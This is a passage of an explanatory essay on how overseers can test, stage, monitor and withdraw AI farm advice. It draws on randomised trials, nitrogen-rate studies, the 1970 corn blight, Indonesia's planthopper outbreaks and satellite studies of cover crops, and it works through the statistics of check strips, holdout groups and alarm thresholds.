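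The overseer can reduce that number by studying only farmers for whom the two versions disagree. Suppose the versions give different recommendations to one farmer in ten, and the better recommendation raises that farmer's yield by 10%. The average difference across all farmers is then 1%, and detecting it takes about 48,000 farmers. The overseer could instead put each farmer's opening question to both versions, keep only the farmers who would get different advice, and randomly assign which answer each one sees. This takes about 480 farmers, found by screening about 4,800. (These figures ignore any differences in clustering.) The overseer has to identify the disagreements before randomizing, because the version a farmer uses will affect what she asks next.

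The third option is to let the software change and test the policy for changing it. Before the trial, the operator writes down when it will update the adviser, which tests a new version has to pass, and what would make it go back to the old one. Farmers in the trial then get the same updates as everybody else, and the trial measures the effect of access to a service run by those rules. The Odisha trial was of this kind, since agronomists revised the messages every week and nobody thought this invalidated the trial.

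Testing the policy is usually the best choice for a service that will keep changing. But a two-season trial may include only two or three major updates, a small sample of what the policy can produce. If one version helped farmers and the next harmed them, the average could hide both effects. Keeping a random tenth of the villages on each old version for an extra season would give some protection against this, and the operator can continue the practice after the trial with holdout groups.

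Under any design, the trial shouldn't change the adviser in ways that farmers outside it won't benefit from. In April 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry, the Kenyan researchers added sessions in 100 of the FarmerChat villages where users share experiences and give feedback to Digital Green. Another 100 villages get a wider sign-up campaign. If Digital Green uses the feedback to tailor the software to Nakuru, the trial could overstate how well FarmerChat works elsewhere. The researchers chose the villages at random and left the remaining 100 alone, so they can at least measure the local effects of the sessions and the campaign.

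### What last year's result says about this year's model

Suppose a trial finds that last year's version of the adviser raised profits by an average of $20 a farm. Whether that result applies to the new version depends mostly on how often it would have given those farmers different advice. The overseer can find out in a few days by putting the trial's saved questions to the new version and having agronomists compare the actions it recommends with the old ones.

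If the new version gives the same recommendation to 90% of farmers, those farmers should do about as well as before. Suppose the changed advice could plausibly cost the other 10% at most $50 a farm compared with the old advice. The average gain then falls by at most $5, from $20 to $15. If the recommendations differ for half the farmers, the average gain could fall by $25, and the trial no longer shows that the adviser is worth having. Bad pesticide advice could cost a farm far more than $50, as Wu's sesame showed, so the overseer should have an agronomist check every changed recipe.

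This calculation assumes that farmers ask the new version the same questions and are as likely to follow its answers. A version that is more fluent or better at understanding local speech may attract different farmers with different problems, and they may trust it more. More trust helps when the advice is good, but it also leads more people to follow bad advice. The calculation is also still based on the weather in the trial's seasons, and a new model doesn't change that.

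Disappointing results need the same care. A better model could well succeed if last year's adviser failed because it gave wrong answers, but it will probably fail too if the cause was that farmers never opened the app or couldn't afford the fertiliser. The trial by Ceballos and colleagues suggests that this second kind of failure is common. In Kenya, most of the personal messages dealt with a specific problem that an agronomist had seen in the farmer's own field, which is about as closely tailored as advice can be. Yet farmers who got personal messages were no more likely than those who got generic ones to say that the advice fitted their crop, and their yields were no higher.

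## How bad advice goes unnoticed across many farms

Few recommendations go through a trial like the one in Odisha, and a faulty one can stay in use for decades. In the earlier example, an adviser recommends 30 pounds too much nitrogen per acre, which costs farmers $12.15 an acre each season. Over a million acres and three seasons, that adds up to about $36 million in lost profit and 90 million pounds of surplus nitrogen. If half of the surplus leaves the fields as nitrate, it causes another $56 million in damage at the price Ransom and colleagues put on such losses.

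A farmer with 500 acres of maize loses about $6,000 a year by following the bad advice. He would care about the loss if he knew of it, but his maize looks healthy, and a weather-related change in yield of 10 bushels an acre from one year to the next moves his income by $22,500. Other people are unlikely to notice the loss either, for reasons familiar to agronomists.

### A fertiliser rule that seemed to confirm itself

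In 1973 the soil scientist George Stanford proposed that maize needs about 1.2 pounds of nitrogen for each bushel the farmer expects to harvest. This became the yield-goal rule. A bigger crop does contain more nitrogen, but part of that nitrogen comes from the soil, and the warm, moist weather that produces a big crop often makes the soil supply more.

During the 1990s, several research groups found that the rule's rates poorly matched the rates that had been most profitable in trials. According to Ransom and colleagues, many states responded at first by adjusting the numbers in the formula. Most of the Corn Belt's public agricultural universities abandoned the rule in the 1990s and early 2000s. Growers still use it widely, partly because it is simple.

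A farmer who follows the rule can easily think it works, because a harvest that matches his forecast looks like evidence for it. Suppose the field on the example curve grew soybeans last year and its owner expects 218 bushels. The rule gives 1.2 × 218, minus 40 for the soybeans, or about 222 pounds. He applies that and harvests 218.5 bushels, almost what he expected. He would have harvested the same amount with 178 pounds, because yield on this curve peaks at 200 pounds and is the same at 178 as at 222. The extra 44 pounds cost him $26 an acre and added no yield.

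It took trials on many fields to show the problem. Until 2005, Ohio recommended 1.21 pounds of nitrogen per bushel of corn. *Trends of Corn Yield, Optimal Nitrogen Rate, and Nitrogen Use Efficiency* (Rakkar and LaBarge, 2025) summarises 431 Ohio trials from 1976 to 2021, over which the yield at the best nitrogen rate rose from 132 to 200 bushels. The rule would have added 82 pounds of nitrogen for those 68 extra bushels, yet the rate that maximised yield did not change significantly.

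That comparison is slightly biased against the rule. Most of the early trials grew maize after maize, while most of the later ones grew it after soybeans, when it needs less fertiliser, so the shift could have hidden a rise in the amount needed. When the two rotations are analysed separately, maize after maize needed 222 pounds throughout, while maize after soybeans needed 0.85 pounds more each year. That increase comes to 38 pounds over 45 years, still less than half of what the rule would have added.

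Other places may differ from Ohio. Baum, Sawyer and colleagues (2025), in *The optimum nitrogen fertilizer rate for maize in the US Midwest*, found that the most profitable nitrogen rate has been rising by 2.7 kilograms per hectare a year, or about 2.4 pounds an acre. Ohio's farm yields have been growing by 1.8 bushels a year, and the rule would add 2.2 pounds of nitrogen for that growth. So the rule may have matched the average increase across the Midwest fairly well, perhaps by luck. The stronger objection is that the rule doesn't identify which fields need more nitrogen than others.

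### When somebody else pays

In Ransom and colleagues' replay, yield-goal tools earned farmers about as much as better methods but caused the most pollution. A farmer has little reason to notice that pollution. Palmero, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty*, reanalysed the same 49 trials to see how far farmers could cut nitrogen before the cuts hurt them.

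Even after the harvest, the 95% probability range for a field's economically optimal nitrogen rate (EONR) was 81 kilograms per hectare wide on average. The team assumed that farmers apply the rate that maximises yield, which probably underestimates how much nitrogen they use, since many apply more. They then calculated what would happen if farmers first cut to the expected EONR and then a little further, to a rate with a 30% chance of being above the true EONR.

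In three representative fields, the two cuts reduced nitrogen by 12 to 16%. Nitrate leaching fell by an average of 13%, and emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, fell by 10%. Across all the fields analysed, yield would probably fall, but only by about 0.5 to 1.4%. If it did, the average farmer would lose $7 a hectare and the rest of society would gain $16 a hectare. Scaled up to eight states, the benefit to society was between $230 million and $529 million.

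Seven dollars a hectare is less than $3 an acre, too little for any farmer to detect in his accounts. The $16 gain goes partly to people who drink the water downstream. They can't trace the nitrate to a particular farm, let alone to the software that advised the farmer, so they have nobody to complain to.

The paper calls the risk of yield loss negligible, which seems too optimistic. The team dropped 17 of the 49 trials, either because the model couldn't identify an optimum or because yield was still rising at the highest rate tested. Fields where yield is still rising at that rate need the most nitrogen, and a farmer doesn't know in April whether he has one. The team also applied each cut to an optimum estimated from that field's own harvest, so the calculation leaves out most of the uncertainty about the coming season's weather.

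The total cost to other people could be much larger than the savings from this modest cut. *Managing nitrogen in maize production for societal gain* (Goodkind, Thakrar and colleagues, 2023) estimates the health and environmental costs of nitrogen on Midwestern maize at six times farmers' profits. Even if the true figure is only a quarter of that, an overseer who looks only at profit will miss more than half of the effect of nitrogen advice.

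### Blaming the wrong thing

When a harvest is bad enough to notice, farmers still have to guess why. Many in Tanzania suspect that traders sell them adulterated fertiliser. Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues (2021), in *Misperceived quality*, interviewed sellers in an important farming region and had samples of their fertiliser tested, and found that its nutrient content met industry standards. But farmers' suspicions lowered what they would pay, and they would have paid more for verified fertiliser.

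Using the product doesn't necessarily correct the belief. Hoel, Michelson and colleagues (2024), in *Misattribution prevents learning*, explain this with a model in which good and bad fertiliser can both lead to good and bad harvests. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 30% chance that her supplier sells bad fertiliser. She expects a poor harvest 40% of the time with good fertiliser and 70% of the time with bad. After one poor harvest, she should raise her estimate to

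(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 43%

She reasoned correctly, yet her estimate is now further from the truth. A run of ordinary seasons would bring it back down, but if 43% is enough to make her stop buying, she won't get that evidence. She will also learn more slowly, or not at all, if she underestimates how often bad weather ruins a crop grown with good fertiliser.

An outsider who can test the product directly can break the cycle without waiting for a harvest. In a randomised trial, Michelson, Magomba and Maertens (*Restoring Trust*, 2024) told sellers and farmers in some Tanzanian markets that the urea sold there had tested well. Farmers' beliefs about its quality improved, and they bought and used more of it.

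The same confusion could hide a bad AI adviser's mistakes. If it recommends too little fertiliser, a farmer who already distrusts the local shop will probably blame the shop for a poor harvest. Farmers could also reject a good adviser because its first season happened to be dry.

People can fail to learn for reasons other than delay and weather. Seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida, Bali, cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods and plant them along the sea floor. A crop takes 35 to 40 days, so a farmer can grow nine or ten a year, and people have farmed seaweed there since the 1980s. Even so, Innovations for Poverty Action's *Farmer Decision-Making and Technology Experimentation in Indonesia* reports that 86% of the farmers sampled couldn't give the size of their pods or say what size would be best.

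Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, ran trials with the farmers and found that the pod sizes the farmers used were particularly far from the best. The farmers did not change their methods when given access to the trial data, but did after the researchers showed them summaries that pointed out how the results varied with pod size. Quick feedback and plenty of data may therefore not be enough if nobody thinks to look at the factor that is wrong.

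### Errors that every farm shares

A bad recommendation is easiest to find when some farms don't follow it. Suppose 1,000 farms each use a different adviser, and the advisers' errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 30 pounds. On the example curve, the average loss is $12.15 an acre, the same as if all 1,000 farms used one adviser whose recommendations were 30 pounds too high.

The farmers are no worse off on average with the single adviser, but its error is much harder to find. When errors are scattered, the farms' records cover rates from about 120 to 240 pounds, and an analyst could fit a curve through them, allowing for differences in soil. With one shared error, all the records from similar fields show 208 pounds, so nobody can use them to work out what 178 would have earned. One farm's surplus nitrogen is also no longer offset by another's shortfall.

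Shared errors can also do damage everywhere at once, as American maize growers found in 1970. To produce hybrid seed, companies have to stop one parent line from pollinating itself, which used to mean paying workers to pull off the tassels by hand. In the 1950s and 1960s the companies switched to plants with a type of cytoplasm (the part of the cell outside the nucleus) that kept them from producing viable pollen. This cytoplasm came from a line found in Texas, and by 1970 roughly 85% of the country's maize carried it.

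Farmers could choose among many hybrids and brands, so the crop looked diverse. But the Texas cytoplasm also made plants highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Warm, wet weather helped the disease spread from the Gulf states into the Corn Belt within a season. The average US yield fell from about 86 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72 in 1970, a loss worth around $1 billion. Seed companies went back to pulling tassels, and within a couple of years most of the vulnerable seed was off the market.

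Better yield measurements wouldn't have prevented this, because the hybrids yielded well for over a decade and their weakness did no harm until the new strain arrived. Researchers in the Philippines had reported unusual blight damage on this cytoplasm in the early 1960s, but American tests hadn't shown the same weakness. It would have helped to ask what all those different hybrids had in common and to keep a larger share of the crop free of it.

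### Insecticide that led to more insects

Indonesia's rice programme gave farmers credit for a package of new varieties, fertiliser and insecticide, and by the mid-1980s the government was paying around 80% of the insecticide's cost. The brown planthopper, a small insect that sucks sap from rice, had been a minor pest, but in the mid-1970s it destroyed enough rice to feed more than two million people for a year. Resistant varieties controlled it for a time while spraying continued, but it returned in 1985 and 1986.

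The spraying was a large part of the cause. Insecticides killed adult planthoppers and the spiders and other predators that normally ate them, but many planthopper eggs survived inside the rice stems. The entomologist Peter Kenmore and his colleagues had shown in Philippine fields that predators could keep planthopper numbers low and that spraying could set off an outbreak.

A farmer might not suspect the spray because it appears to work at first. Suppose it kills 90% of the planthoppers and nearly all of their predators, and that planthoppers multiply by 1.5 each month with predators around and by 6 without them. After one month, a sprayed field would have about 60% fewer planthoppers than an unsprayed one, but after two months it would have about 60% more.

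| Time since spraying | Planthoppers in the unsprayed field | Planthoppers in the sprayed field |
|---|---|---|
| Just after | 100 | 10 |
| 1 month | 150 | 60 |
| 2 months | 225 | 360 |
| 3 months | 338 | 2,160 |

For a month or more the sprayed field is plainly better. When it fills with planthoppers later in the season, the obvious response is to spray again, which makes things worse. If all the neighbours are spraying too, the farmer has no unsprayed field for comparison.

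In November 1986 President Suharto banned 57 insecticides from use on rice, and by 1989 the government had ended the subsidy. Rice production kept growing. The decision depended on entomologists who had counted predators as well as pests, because anyone who counted only planthoppers in the first few weeks would have concluded that the insecticide worked.

### What complaints leave out

*Cover crops help the climate and environment but most farmers say no* (McFetridge, 2023) describes an Illinois farmer, Doug Downs, who easily found the cause of a loss. In 2019 Downs planted rye in one field as a cover crop, which protects the soil between harvests, but planted none in an identical field across the road. The spring was wet, and the rye field stayed so soggy that for weeks he couldn't get in to kill the rye and plant soybeans. He says the rye cost him $250 an acre.

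Downs could see the mud, and he had a comparison field across the road. Most losses from cover crops are smaller and harder to attribute. Suppose the owner of one acre in 100 loses $250 and complains, while the owners of the other 99 lose $20 an acre and say nothing. An operator who fixed every reported problem would still leave about 89% of the damage in place.

Complaints can also suggest the wrong remedy. An adviser adjusted to reports like Downs's would warn farmers about cover crops in wet springs. But *Recent cover crop adoption* (Deines, Guan and colleagues, 2022), a satellite study of thousands of fields, found that yield losses tended to be larger where spring rainfall was lower. Rye uses up water before the main crop needs it, and a farmer who loses a few bushels that way has no waterlogged field to report.

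Surveying satisfied users is not a reliable way to detect bad advice. SARE's *2026 National Cover Crop Report Shows Continued Expansion of Cover Crop Use* (2026) covers an online survey of 657 farmers, in which the average reported yield gain from cover crops was 3.5 bushels an acre for maize and 1.4 for soybeans. Almost half of the cover-crop users had been planting them for at least ten years. Farmers who had lost money on cover crops would be less likely to have continued that long or to answer a survey about them.

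### What 90,000 fields showed about cover crops

The US government had spent more than $100 million a year since 2016 subsidising cover crops, mainly to benefit soil and water. Deines and colleagues used satellite images to study how cover crops affected yields on ordinary farms. Images taken outside the main growing season show which fields are green when they would otherwise be bare, and summer images give an estimate of yield. The team studied over 90,000 fields in six Corn Belt states in 2019 and 2020, comparing those that had grown cover crops for at least three years with those that hadn't.

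They made the comparison with a *causal forest*, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each tree splits the fields into small groups with similar characteristics, such as soil quality and rainfall, then compares yields with and without cover crops inside each group. Averaging over the trees estimates the effect for each kind of field.

Fields with cover crops yielded 5.5% less maize and 3.5% less soybean on average. Stanford University's *There’s room for improvement in a popular climate-smart agricultural practice* (2022) puts the losses at about $40 an acre for maize and $20 for soybeans, on top of the $40 it costs to grow the cover crop. David Lobell, the study's senior author, said he was surprised the effect was so negative and that the team had rechecked everything.

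The maize loss is more than three times the $12.15 in the nitrogen example, but it would still be hard to see on one farm. A 5.5% loss on a 180-bushel crop is about 10 bushels. With the variation assumed earlier between neighbouring strips, a farmer would need eight pairs of strips to have a good chance of detecting that loss in one season, and few farmers have any paired strips.

Some Iowa farmers did run test strips. Practical Farmers of Iowa's *Winter Cereal Rye Cover Crop Effect on Cash Crop Yield* covers trials at 12 sites between 2008 and 2019 that compared rye with bare winter soil, and reports little or no harm in 63 of 70 site-years. Of the 39 site-years for maize, five had significant yield losses, averaging 19 bushels, and three had significant gains. The other 31 were counted as no difference.

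As in the small nitrogen trials, some of those could include real losses that went undetected. If each site had four pairs of strips, a 10-bushel loss would be statistically significant less than half the time, even at the lenient 10% level these trials used.

Still, the strip trials are real evidence that these farms lost less than the satellite average. If the true loss had been 10 bushels, the trials should have found about 17 significant losses, but they found only five. The farmers had also learned from their first year, adjusting their planters to cope with the rye residue and planning to kill the rye 10 to 14 days before planting. The satellite study by Deines and colleagues included everyone who planted cover crops, however well they did it, and had no data on species or timing.

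The most serious objection to the satellite study is confounding. Farmers often put cover crops on their poorer fields, and soil maps don't record everything that makes a field poor. If the forest matched fields on mapped soil quality but the cover-cropped ones were also more compacted, it would attribute the effect of compaction to the cover crop. Comparing the same field's yields in years with and without a cover crop removes the effect of differences between fields that don't change over time. With satellite yields from the Midwest, this method showed a 0.7% gain for maize instead of a loss, although that estimate includes fields with only one year of cover crops.

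The study also covers only two seasons, and the spring of 2019 was exceptionally wet. Long-term benefits may not have had time to appear. J. Arbuckle, a professor at Iowa State University, told McFetridge that farmers might reduce the losses over six or seven years. A cover crop can also delay planting, which changes how green the maize is on a given date, so a model that estimates yield from greenness could be slightly off for fields with cover crops.

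The type of cover crop probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. *Global synthesis of cover crop impacts on main crop yield* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,027 yield records from 104 articles and found an average gain of 2.6%. Legumes such as clover and vetch, which add nitrogen to the soil, raised yields by 9.8%. Other cover crops, including rye, which most Corn Belt farmers plant, had no significant effect on average.

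NASA's *Midwest farmers using cover crops take small yield hit* reports that almost all farmers who used cover crops for three or more years had lower yields as a result. The method can't show this for any individual farm, because it estimates each field's effect from other fields like it. More cautiously, cover crops as Corn Belt farmers were growing them, mostly rye, probably reduced maize yields in those two years, possibly by well under 5.5%. Joe McClure, research director at the Iowa Soybean Association, told McFetridge that the result largely agreed with his organisation's research but that the team should check it with field studies. His suggestion seems right, because satellite data can cheaply show where to look, and strips can then test whether the loss is real and whether killing the rye earlier prevents it.

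The comparison was possible only because most farmers hadn't taken the advice. According to NASA, cover crops occupied 1.8% of cropland in the six states in 2011 and 7.2% in 2021, which left plenty of fields without them for comparison. If nearly everyone had adopted cover crops, the few fields without them would have been unusual.

### What AI changes

Shared errors are older than computers, as the yield-goal rule and the Texas cytoplasm show, but the yield-goal rule varied from place to place. Ransom and colleagues list an Iowa version that used 1.22 pounds of nitrogen per bushel on most soils and 0.9 on one group of silty ones. For a 180-bushel crop, that is 220 pounds or 162, so there was some variation in how much farmers applied. An AI company can change its advice to every user in a day, leaving no such variation to compare.

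Different advisers may also share a fault without anybody realising. Several farm apps with different names can run on the same language model, much as seed brands shared one cytoplasm. An overseer can test for this by putting the same questions to each app and counting how often they are wrong on the same ones. Suppose two apps each get 10% of answers wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1% of questions, and a farmer who checks one app against the other will catch nine in ten of its errors. If both are wrong on 8%, the farmer will catch only two in ten and will feel more confident about the other eight.

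Personalised answers create a newer problem because they leave no single recommendation to check. Universities printed the yield-goal rule, so anybody with trial data could test it. A chatbot can give one farmer a rate of 165 pounds of nitrogen per acre and another 210, and each figure might be reasonable for that field.

An overseer can still check the average recommended rate. If rates vary between fields with a standard deviation of 40 pounds, a random sample of 400 recommendations gives the average to within about 4 pounds. Iowa's average optimum from 2023 to 2025 was 197 pounds, so an adviser that averaged 227 on similar fields there would stand out before harvest. The average can hide errors that cancel, such as too much nitrogen after soybeans and too little after maize, so the overseer should repeat the check for each rotation and soil type.

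Personalisation may even restore some of the differences in advice between farms that a printed rule removes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two farmers with identical fields could ask the same question and get recommendations of 170 and 200 pounds. This serves the farmers badly, but it makes the difference between their fields almost random, as it would be in an experiment. The overseer would have to separate this randomness from differences in how farmers phrase their questions, because a farmer who gives more detail may also farm differently. Asking the model each saved question 20 times would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

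All of this depends on logs, which are the biggest improvement AI services offer over older advisers. Nobody can reconstruct which Ohio farms followed the yield-goal rule in 1985, or what a particular extension agent told them. An AI service can store every question and answer with the date and software version. If agronomists discover in 2028 that a recommended rate was too high, the operator could look up which farmers received it.

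But a log of conversations ends with the recommendation, so it doesn't show what the farmer applied or what the field earned unless somebody collects that too. It can also leave out the factor that matters, just as the seaweed farmers overlooked pod size. If the adviser never asks what grew in the field last year, its operator could search millions of conversations without finding that the advice was wrong mainly after soybeans.

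## Releasing, monitoring and withdrawing advice

An operator can match its advice with harvests only if it plans for that before release. It can't add a comparison strip in October, when the crop has already grown, and a company that has already signed up a million acres has a strong incentive to interpret its results favorably.

### What to write down beforehand

The operator should save a record of every recommendation, including the software version, what the farmer entered, the weather and price data the AI used, its advice and its confidence in that advice. California has long required something similar of human advisers. Section 12003 of the California Food and Agricultural Code, whose text dates from 1988, requires a pest control adviser to put every recommendation in writing, sign and date it, and give it to the grower before anyone sprays. The recommendation must name the pest, crop,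 product, dose and acreage, and warn of any damage the adviser should have known was possible. The dealer and the person spraying also get copies. If a pesticide shop had received Wu's recipe with the word "sesame" on it, someone there might have stopped him.

Stated confidence is useful because an overseer can check some of it before harvest. Palmero and colleagues found that the EONR of a field was uncertain by 26 to 74% even after the yields were known. An overseer can therefore tell from the log alone that an adviser is overconfident if it claims in April to know the best rate within 5%.

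The operator should also write down which results will stop the release, who has the authority to stop it, and which older version will take over. Agreeing on this later is much harder, because bad results on a farm can usually be blamed on something else, such as a wet spring or fertiliser spread late, and that explanation may be true. The operator also has to keep the older version working, which means checking that the supplier of the underlying model won't retire that model mid-season.

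### The first 20,000 acres

Suppose a new version recommends 30 pounds too much nitrogen per acre, which costs farmers $12.15 an acre. In the first season, the error would cost them about $12 million if the version were released on a million acres, but $243,000 if it were released on 20,000 acres.

At 80 acres a field, 20,000 acres is 250 fields. The overseer puts a *check strip*, managed without the new advice, in 200 of them and compares its profit with that of the strip beside it. As in the earlier calculations, the differences between paired strips have a standard deviation of $45, and the season shifts all of them together by an amount with a standard deviation of $9. The standard error after one season is

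√(9² + 45² ÷ 200) = $9.55 an acre

and the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 times that, or about $27. An error of $12.15 would show up as a statistically significant loss only about a quarter of the time. More strips would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave the smallest detectable difference at $25.

A clean first season is therefore weak evidence that the advice is good, and the wording of the stopping rule matters a great deal. Many operators would expand unless they saw a significant loss. A stricter rule would allow expansion only if the results rule out a loss of more than $12.15 (one-sided 5% test), which requires a measured gain of at least $3.55.

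| True effect of the advice, per acre | Chance of expanding unless the loss is significant | Chance of expanding only if a $12.15 loss is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| $30 loss | 12% | Under 1% |
| $12.15 loss | 75% | 5% |
| None | 98% | 35% |
| $12.15 gain | Over 99% | 82% |

The lenient rule lets through three-quarters of the advisers that lose $12.15. The strict rule stops nearly all of them but also delays about one in five good advisers.

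These figures depend on the assumed year effect. Iowa's recent swings in the optimum rate suggest an effect of about $22. If it is that large, one season can reveal only losses above $62 an acre, and the strict rule would delay about seven in ten advisers that gain $12.15.

The first season can reliably reveal a gross error, such as a mix-up of units. If the adviser recommends 178 pounds per acre but the farmer's machine applies 178 pounds per hectare, the crop gets only 72 pounds per acre and the farmer loses about $150 an acre. That would cost $3 million on 20,000 acres and $150 million on a million acres. A cap on the recommended rate wouldn't prevent this, because the recommendation was fine. Such mistakes are easy to make. The OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, includes an AI-written summary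 that gives Wu's 150 mu as 150 acres, six times the true area.

### What waiting costs

If the new version gains $12.15 an acre, keeping it off the other 980,000 acres costs farmers $11.9 million a season. That is 49 times what the small release would have lost if the advice had instead reduced earnings by $12.15 an acre. An overseer who counts only the harm from bad advice will nearly always wait too long to extend good advice to the remaining acres.

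Waiting doesn't speed up learning either, because the evidence comes from the 200 check strips, which the operator could have whether the advice covers 20,000 acres or a million. On money alone, then, an adviser that is more likely to gain $12.15 than to lose it should go to everyone at once. The reason to start small is that unforeseen errors can cost far more than $12.15, and earlier tests reveal little about an adviser. Nearly every sensible nitrogen tool looked profitable when researchers replayed it on old trials.

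A reasonable compromise is to fix the total loss that the operator is prepared to cover, and let the acreage grow as the worst plausible loss shrinks:

acres = affordable loss ÷ worst plausible loss per acre

With $243,000 to cover losses and a worst case of losing $12.15 an acre, the release starts at 20,000 acres. If the strips show an average gain of $12 an acre after one season, the worst plausible result is a loss of $3.70 an acre, so the release can grow to 66,000 acres. If the average is the same after a second season, the worst plausible result is a gain, and everyone can have the new version.

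The formula takes much longer to allow full release when the gain is smaller. With an average gain of $5, it allows 23,000 acres after one season, 40,000 after two and only 120,000 after five. By then the limit is too low, because full release would most likely earn farmers $5 million a year and would plausibly lose them no more than $2 million. The operator should therefore release the advice fully and keep the strips in place.

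For advice that could kill a crop or poison someone, the worst plausible loss is so large that the formula allows very little acreage, so qualified people should keep approving each recommendation.

Delaying useful advice can cost far more than the error in this example. If N-FACT is worth $432 million a year to Iowa's farmers, as the Iowa Nitrogen Initiative estimates, a one-season delay would have cost them more than a thousand times as much as a $12.15-per-acre error on 20,000 acres.

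### Holdout groups

Check strips test one decision at a time. To measure how the new version affects a whole farm, including what farmers later ask it, the operator needs a *holdout group* of randomly chosen users who keep the old version for a set time.

A staged release already makes some farms wait, so they can serve as the holdout group if the operator chooses the first farms by lottery from those that want to join. If the operator starts with its keenest customers instead, differences between them and the waiting farms will confound the comparison.

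After full release, a small holdout group is enough. Suppose a million acres belong to 2,000 farms of 500 acres, and profit varies between farms with a standard deviation of $100 an acre after allowing for each farm's past results. With the same $9 year effect, a holdout of 200 farms gives an estimate of the new version's effect with a standard error of $11.70 an acre. Raising the holdout to 1,000 farms reduces that only to $10.05. If the new version gains $12.15 an acre, farms in the smaller holdout forgo $1.2 million a season in total, and those in the larger one forgo $6.1 million.

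How long each farm should stay in the group depends on the effect being studied. Rotating the farms every year is fairer, but it would hide effects that build up slowly, such as the loss of leftover nitrogen from the soil. The operator can rotate most of the group and ask a few dozen farms to stay for five years or more, and it should pay those farms for staying. Safety fixes have to go to everyone at once, whichever version they use.

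The holdout also preserves some of the variety in farmers' rates that makes a shared error possible to find.

### Who pays for the check strips

If the advice is good, the farmer with a one-acre check strip loses $12.15 on it. Keeping the strip separate at harvest is a bigger burden. Minnesota's nitrogen programme pays the farmer and crop adviser a combined $2,200 per trial, so 200 strips at that price would cost $440,000. That's more than the $243,000 at stake on the first 20,000 acres, so the strips wouldn't be worth paying for on those acres alone. But the operator also uses the result to decide what to do on the other 980,000 acres, and spread over the full million, the strips cost 44 cents an acre.

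The operator should pay, because all its users benefit from the results from one farmer's strip. A flat fee is better than compensation for measured losses, which would reward a farmer for managing the strip badly. Strips with no nitrogen at all need a much larger fee, since they lose about $427 an acre on the example curve.

The fields should be a random sample of those that got the advice. Some farmers will refuse, and the operator should record who they are and what they usually apply, so that the overseer can check whether the remaining fields are typical. At a million acres, 200 strips is about one field in 60. It makes sense to draw more of them from fields where the new advice differs most from the old, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

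### Matching alarms to the delay

No single alarm covers everything that can go wrong, because the damage comes at such different speeds.

| Alarm | When it comes | What it can catch | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury reports | Hours or days | Dead or scorched crops | Block the product for that crop on the first credible report |
| Canopy checks | Midsummer | A severe shortage of nitrogen | Tell the affected farmers and look for the cause |
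| Harvest comparison | Autumn | Losses above about $27 an acre in the first season | Shrink the release or restore the old version |
| Sentinel sites | Five years or more | Resistance, or a change in the best rate | Recalibrate or drop the advice |

If one in ten farmers with a damaged crop reports it, an average of ten farms will suffer damage by the time the first report arrives. If half of them report it, the average falls to two. Messaging farmers three days after spraying to ask for a photograph of the field could prevent more damage than refining the model.

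The operator may also already have a report without knowing it. Wu complained to the chatbot, which named fomesafen as the cause, so the company's log presumably recorded both the injury and the diagnosis. Software that searches new conversations for mentions of dead or yellowing crops and forwards those conversations to an agronomist would have found Wu's complaint that day.

For a canopy check, the overseer compares how green the advised crop is with the check strip next to it. The maize that got 72 pounds instead of 178 would be visibly yellow by July. A surplus hardly shows, so a crop that looks as green as the strip is not a reason to use the advice more widely.

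*Sentinel sites* are fields where researchers repeat the same measurements every year, whatever the adviser recommends. Iowa's network of nitrogen trials already does much of this. It has also been recruiting manured fields, which made up about 18% of the 2025 trials, according to Iowa Corn. A sentinel network should seek out such farms, where a general recommendation is most likely to fail.

### Looking at the results every year

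If new advice makes no difference, an overseer who tests the accumulated results at the 5% level each autumn for five years has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Drug trials have the same problem when a monitoring committee checks the data while patients are still enrolling. One solution, from the statistician Stuart Pocock, is to use a stricter threshold for every test. With five tests, a threshold of about 1.6% brings the overall risk back to 5%. But with this stricter threshold, an overseer might need six seasons instead of five to confirm a $12.15 loss.

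Splitting the results into groups causes more false alarms than the yearly tests do. If the overseer tests 50 combinations of county and crop rotation, about two or three will show a significant difference by chance each season. A surprising loss after soybeans in one county is a good reason to put more strips there next year, but not to withdraw the advice everywhere.

When the possible harm is severe, the overseer should accept false alarms. Blocking a herbicide for a week over reported damage that turns out to be from frost inconveniences some farmers, but waiting for statistical significance could let the herbicide destroy more fields.

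### When the right rate moves

Advice can go wrong without any change in the software. Baum and colleagues found that the best nitrogen rate in the Midwest rose steadily, by about 2.4 pounds an acre a year. This was a surprise because agronomists had long assumed that the rate varied with the weather around a fixed level. The study covered 1991 to 2021 and used 379 results from long-term experiments and 176 from short-term ones, according to Iowa State University's *Hayes publishes in Nature Communications* (2025). Roepke (2025) reports in *Ideal Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates in Corn Belt Have Been Climbing for Decades* that the main causes were wetter springs, which wash more nitrogen away, and larger crops, which take more of it from the soil.

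This kind of change, called *drift*, does little harm at first. If an adviser recommended the best rate at release and never changed it, the recommendation would be 12 pounds too low after five years, costing about $2 an acre. After ten years it would be 24 pounds too low and cost $7.80 an acre, and after 20 years it would cost about $31.

It's easy to see how researchers missed it. If yearly averages scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 27 pounds, as Iowa's did from 2023 to 2025, then n years of averages give the slope of the trend a standard error of

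27 × √(12 ÷ (n³ − n)) pounds a year

It takes about 23 years of data for a trend of 2.4 pounds a year to equal 2.8 standard errors. Ten years of data could reveal only a trend of 8 pounds a year or more. With three years, the estimated trend mostly reflects weather, and a line through Iowa's averages for 2023 to 2025 falls by 12.5 pounds a year.

Farmers may have noticed the rise in optimum rates sooner. Michael Castellano, who co-wrote the study, told Roepke that they "knew optimum rates were increasing before we did", and surveys show that farmers had been applying more as well. An operator can use this by recording when farmers override the adviser and in which direction. If experienced growers in one district start adding 20 pounds to every recommendation, that's worth investigating, though they could be wrong, as Iowa's farmers were when they applied far too much in 2025.

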